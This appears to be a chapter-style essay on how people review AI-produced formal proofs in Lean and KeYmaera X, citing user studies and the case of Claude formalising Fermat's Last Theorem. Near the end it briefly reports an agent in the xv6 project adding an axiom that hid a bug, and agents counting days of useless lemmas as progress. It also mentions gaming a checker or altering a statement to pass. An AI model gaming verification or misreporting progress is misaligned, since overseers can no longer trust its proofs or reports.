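In August 2026, Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The work took 11 days, and Anthropic describes it as largely autonomous. According to Anthropic's technical report, the proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and 13 million lines of code, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. Reading all 13 million lines at one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would take about 17 years.

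Kevin Buzzard needed a borrowed 96-core machine to compile the proof, but the theorem's statement is only a couple of lines long, so a reader can quickly see what Claude proved.

The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to review. According to Xena, the file with the formal statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups, which don't belong to any of the infinite families. At five minutes a line, one person could check the definitions in about 12 weeks. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

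### What a reviewer can skip

A reviewer can skip the proof steps because the kernel checks each of them against fixed rules, but the kernel can't check whether a definition matches its name. Suppose a proof about two cars defines a collision as a distance below zero. Distances are never negative, so the theorem that the cars never collide would hold even if they could crash. A reviewer has to look up the definition to notice this. The reviewer also has to read the assumptions, because the theorem covers only systems that satisfy them.

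A bad loop invariant cannot make a false theorem pass, because the invariant is part of the proof. Reviewers can still find mistakes in the system model by reading it, since it is usually short and holds in every state the loop reaches. If the invariant of a train controller includes v=0, for example, the proof is about a train that never moves. Engineers who later change the controller also need the invariant, because it is the property they have to preserve.

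Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured how much a reviewer can skip in ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026. The Lean proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. But the statement files also introduce 218 new definitions, even where Lean's mathematical library may already have a suitable one. Many people have used and corrected the library's definitions, whereas a reviewer has to check each new one from scratch. Statements in dL are easier to check in this respect because the logic fixes what a choice, a loop or a differential equation means.

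One of the ten results is a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns infinite groups. Its statement has 223 lines, and Kallel and El Louadi estimate that a reader who knows both Lean and a specialised area of algebra could read it in an afternoon. A critic objected within a day that the groups in the counterexample lack a property the conjecture requires. Four weeks later the dispute was still open, and no specialist had publicly explained what the statement means.

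Reading the statement seems enough to settle this objection, although Kallel and El Louadi think it isn't, because the objection concerns how certain lemmas apply to the groups. By their own account, the statement explicitly requires the disputed property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel has already checked that the groups have it. The critic may have been arguing about the part that a reviewer can skip, though a reviewer would still need to read the other definitions.

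They also argue that no tool can check whether a formal statement matches an informal question, because a mechanical comparison would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would have to check that version too. For this reason nobody can prove a match, but people aren't the only ones who can judge it, since a language model can also read both versions and give a fallible opinion.

Careful human reading can find errors. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one researcher compared 300 formal programming problems with their descriptions, part by part and without AI help. The review found errors in 21 problems, and an attempt to prove a program correct exposed an error in one more. Easy problems had the highest error rate, 9.7 percent compared with 5.5 percent for hard ones, so reviewers should not skip statements that look simple. A proof shows only that a program and its specification agree,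 so it cannot reveal a misunderstanding that appears in both.

### The objection that nobody understands the proof

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think that a proof nobody can read has little value, even if a computer has checked it. They first argued this in 1979 with Alan Perlis. In their view, mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using its ideas elsewhere. Formal proofs about programs are too long and tedious for this, so mathematicians cannot come to trust them in the same way.

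DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, after OpenAI released its 722 mathematics papers. They write that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all" and make three objections.

One objection is that somebody still has to check the definitions. Euler gave a proof that a solid with flat faces satisfies V−E+F=2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube has 8−12+6=2. But a cube with a smaller cube cut out of its interior has twice as many of each, which gives 4. Euler had assumed that solids have no such cavities, and mathematicians debated for a century before they had a precise definition. An engineer's first definition of "collision" could have a similar gap. This is a good reason to review statements carefully, but not a reason to read every proof step.

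The second objection is that the checking software also needs checking. The Collatz bug shows this is a real problem, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate it. They say nanoda missed the false disproof because it shared blind spots with Lean, but the two checkers had unrelated bugs.

Their third objection is that even a correct proof is useless if nobody can learn from it. That may be a serious loss for mathematics, where people want new ideas as well as true theorems. But a train passenger needs the train to stop, not to learn from the proof, so in a checked safety proof a correct statement matters more than a readable argument.

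The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a milder position in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes results that Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority, because he has not convinced himself by studying them. Requiring that kind of study is reasonable for a mathematician, but few people who depend on a braking system could do it.

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, concludes that the 1979 paper was right that acceptance of a proof is a social process but wrong about how that process would develop. By 2026, people trusted the kernel to check proofs and argued about the statements being proved.

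Kallel and El Louadi point out that a reader who follows an argument line by line also checks the statement in passing. Somebody working through the proof about the two cars would soon wonder why it never mentions braking. When a kernel checks the proof instead, people have to set aside time to check the statement separately.

### Do people understand open goals?

KeYmaera X's designers built its interface to help people take over from automatic search, but as of 2017 they had not tested whether it does. Mitsch and Platzer wrote that year that "the experiments are yet to be conducted" and that their evidence was anecdotal. No such experiment seems to have appeared since.

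Most of the available evidence comes from KeY, the prover for Java programs on which the original KeYmaera was based. *How to Put Usability into Focus* (Beckert, Grebing and Böhl, 2014) reports on group discussions with seven users of KeY and five of Isabelle. A typical complaint was that people lost track of the proof after an automatic search. The search did not always show which rules it had applied, and the goal it left looked different from the last one users had seen.

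*Seamless Interactive Program Verification*, by Grebing, Klamroth and Ulbrich, reports that people observed working with KeY kept switching between the program and the proof to find out which formula came from where. One participant put a text editor showing the program next to the prover's window. Grebing and colleagues suspect that a major bottleneck is how hard unfinished proofs are to understand.

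*Integrating Symbolic Execution, Debugging and Verification* (Hentschel, 2016) introduces a tool that displays a KeY proof much as a debugger displays a running program. In a controlled experiment, people understood proofs better with this tool than with KeY's own interface.

Pfeifer, Ulbrich and Drodt (2026), in *A New Interaction Concept for Interactive and Autoactive Program Verification*, wrote the open goal directly into the Java code, as assumptions and as claims still to prove. Six experts each looked for one flaw with the new view and then another with the old one. All of them found both flaws, in 9.8 minutes on average with the new view and 11.0 with the old. One person, who took 1 minute with the new view and 12 with the old, accounts for this difference. Without that person, the averages are 11.6 and 10.8, so the old view was faster. However, the experts already knew the old view,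 and they understood the new one without any explanation.

Even these experts, working on a program of about 40 lines, needed around ten minutes to find a small mistake, so an engineer could hardly review hundreds of open goals from an AI in a day.

### Working with an AI and a prover

Studies of people who use AI for formal proofs are small, and their results are mixed. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, gave seven people six mathematical proofs each to translate into Lean, three with AI tools and three without. The tools raised the chance of a correct result by 30 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 10 to 50) but had no significant effect on translation time.

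Five of the seven people still did most of the work themselves. The person who relied most on AI solved only one of the six problems, but also had little experience with Lean and mathematics, so relying on AI may not explain the low score.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports a similar benefit. Seven master's students succeeded more often and worked faster when they used an AI tool to write specifications and loop invariants for small programs.

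In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025) asked 25 programmers to repair faulty programs until a prover accepted them. The ten who could use AI solved fewer tasks than the other 15, and none of the ten solved the hardest one. Some got stuck in what the paper calls a hallucination loop: the AI suggested a plausible repair, the prover rejected it, and the programmer asked for another without understanding why the first had failed.

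Inexperienced programmers sent the AI 25 messages on average, while experienced ones sent about five. The AI was GPT-4o mini, which was weak even in 2025, and a current model would probably solve most of these tasks alone. But people could get into the same loop of repeated messages with a stronger AI on harder problems.

The prover rejected bad repairs, so relying too much on the AI mostly wasted these programmers' time. Relying on it for the formal statement would be more dangerous, because no prover checks whether a statement has the right meaning.

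Engineers who leave all the easy proofs to an AI may also, over time, become less able to help when it gets stuck on a hard one. Mitsch and Platzer proposed testing for a similar effect in students, by checking whether those who control simple proofs directly later do better on complex ones than those who let the software do everything.

### When an AI should stop and ask

The tactic `unfold` always stops at a loop or a differential equation, so the user knows why it stopped. An AI agent has no such stopping point and can try another lemma, rewrite its plan or, if nothing prevents it, change the problem. In the xv6 project, some agents added lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal, and one added an axiom that hid a bug. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an account of an early version of Claude Code, found that the agent could complete many proof steps alone but needed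 a human "project manager".

Whether an agent should keep going depends on why the proof failed. Pfeifer and colleagues list three possible reasons: the program is wrong, the specification is wrong or too weak, or the automatic search is not good enough.

If the agent finds a run of the system that violates the claim, it should immediately stop trying to prove the claim. The claim is false, so the agent can get a proof accepted only by exploiting a flaw in the checker or by changing the statement.

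If the agent only lacks an idea, it should usually keep trying for a while before asking for help. GPT-5 needed a second set of attempts to solve the predator-prey problem, but both sets together probably cost less than an hour of an expert's time. It is therefore sensible for the agent to ask when it reaches a spending limit or when repeated attempts end in the same open goal. The software around the agent should enforce these rules, because an agent may add lemmas for days and count them as progress.

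The agent can keep working on other goals while it waits for a person to help with a difficult one. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes the platform on which Claude proved Fermat's Last Theorem as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. People and agents can work on different parts of the tree at the same time.

### What a useful request contains

Suppose an AI is trying to prove that the bouncing ball from the first section never rises above its starting height H, and it has not thought of energy. It could send an engineer this request:

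```
Open goal:        0≤h≤H  ⊢  [h'=v, v'=−g & h≥0] h≤H
Origin:           flight phase, with 0≤h≤H as the loop invariant
Counterexample:   g=10, H=10, h=10, v=1: the ball rises to 10.05
Can this happen?  not in 10,000 simulated drops from rest
Tried:            fixed limits on the speed; all fail at h=H
Statement:        unchanged
Question:         what limits the ball's speed at a given height?
```

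The engineer does not have to read the proof. The counterexample shows what is going wrong, and the simulations suggest that the invariant is too weak, not that the claim is false. An engineer who knows some physics could strengthen it with the energy bound, v² ≤ 2g(H−h). If the engineer forgets the 2, the proof will remain incomplete.

The prover can confirm the open goal and the counterexample in the request, and anyone can repeat the simulations. But the engineer should be cautious about the AI's claim that all fixed speed limits fail, because nobody has proved it.

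A question about the real system needs more care. If the AI asks whether a bounce can add energy and someone wrongly answers no, that answer becomes a false assumption, and the kernel will still accept proofs that use it. The person who answers should know the floor and have time to check whether it moves, because a moving floor can add energy. Kallel and El Louadi recommend making the review of formal statements a named job, with credit and, where possible, pay, because otherwise it tends not to happen. Whoever has that job should also answer questions like this one.
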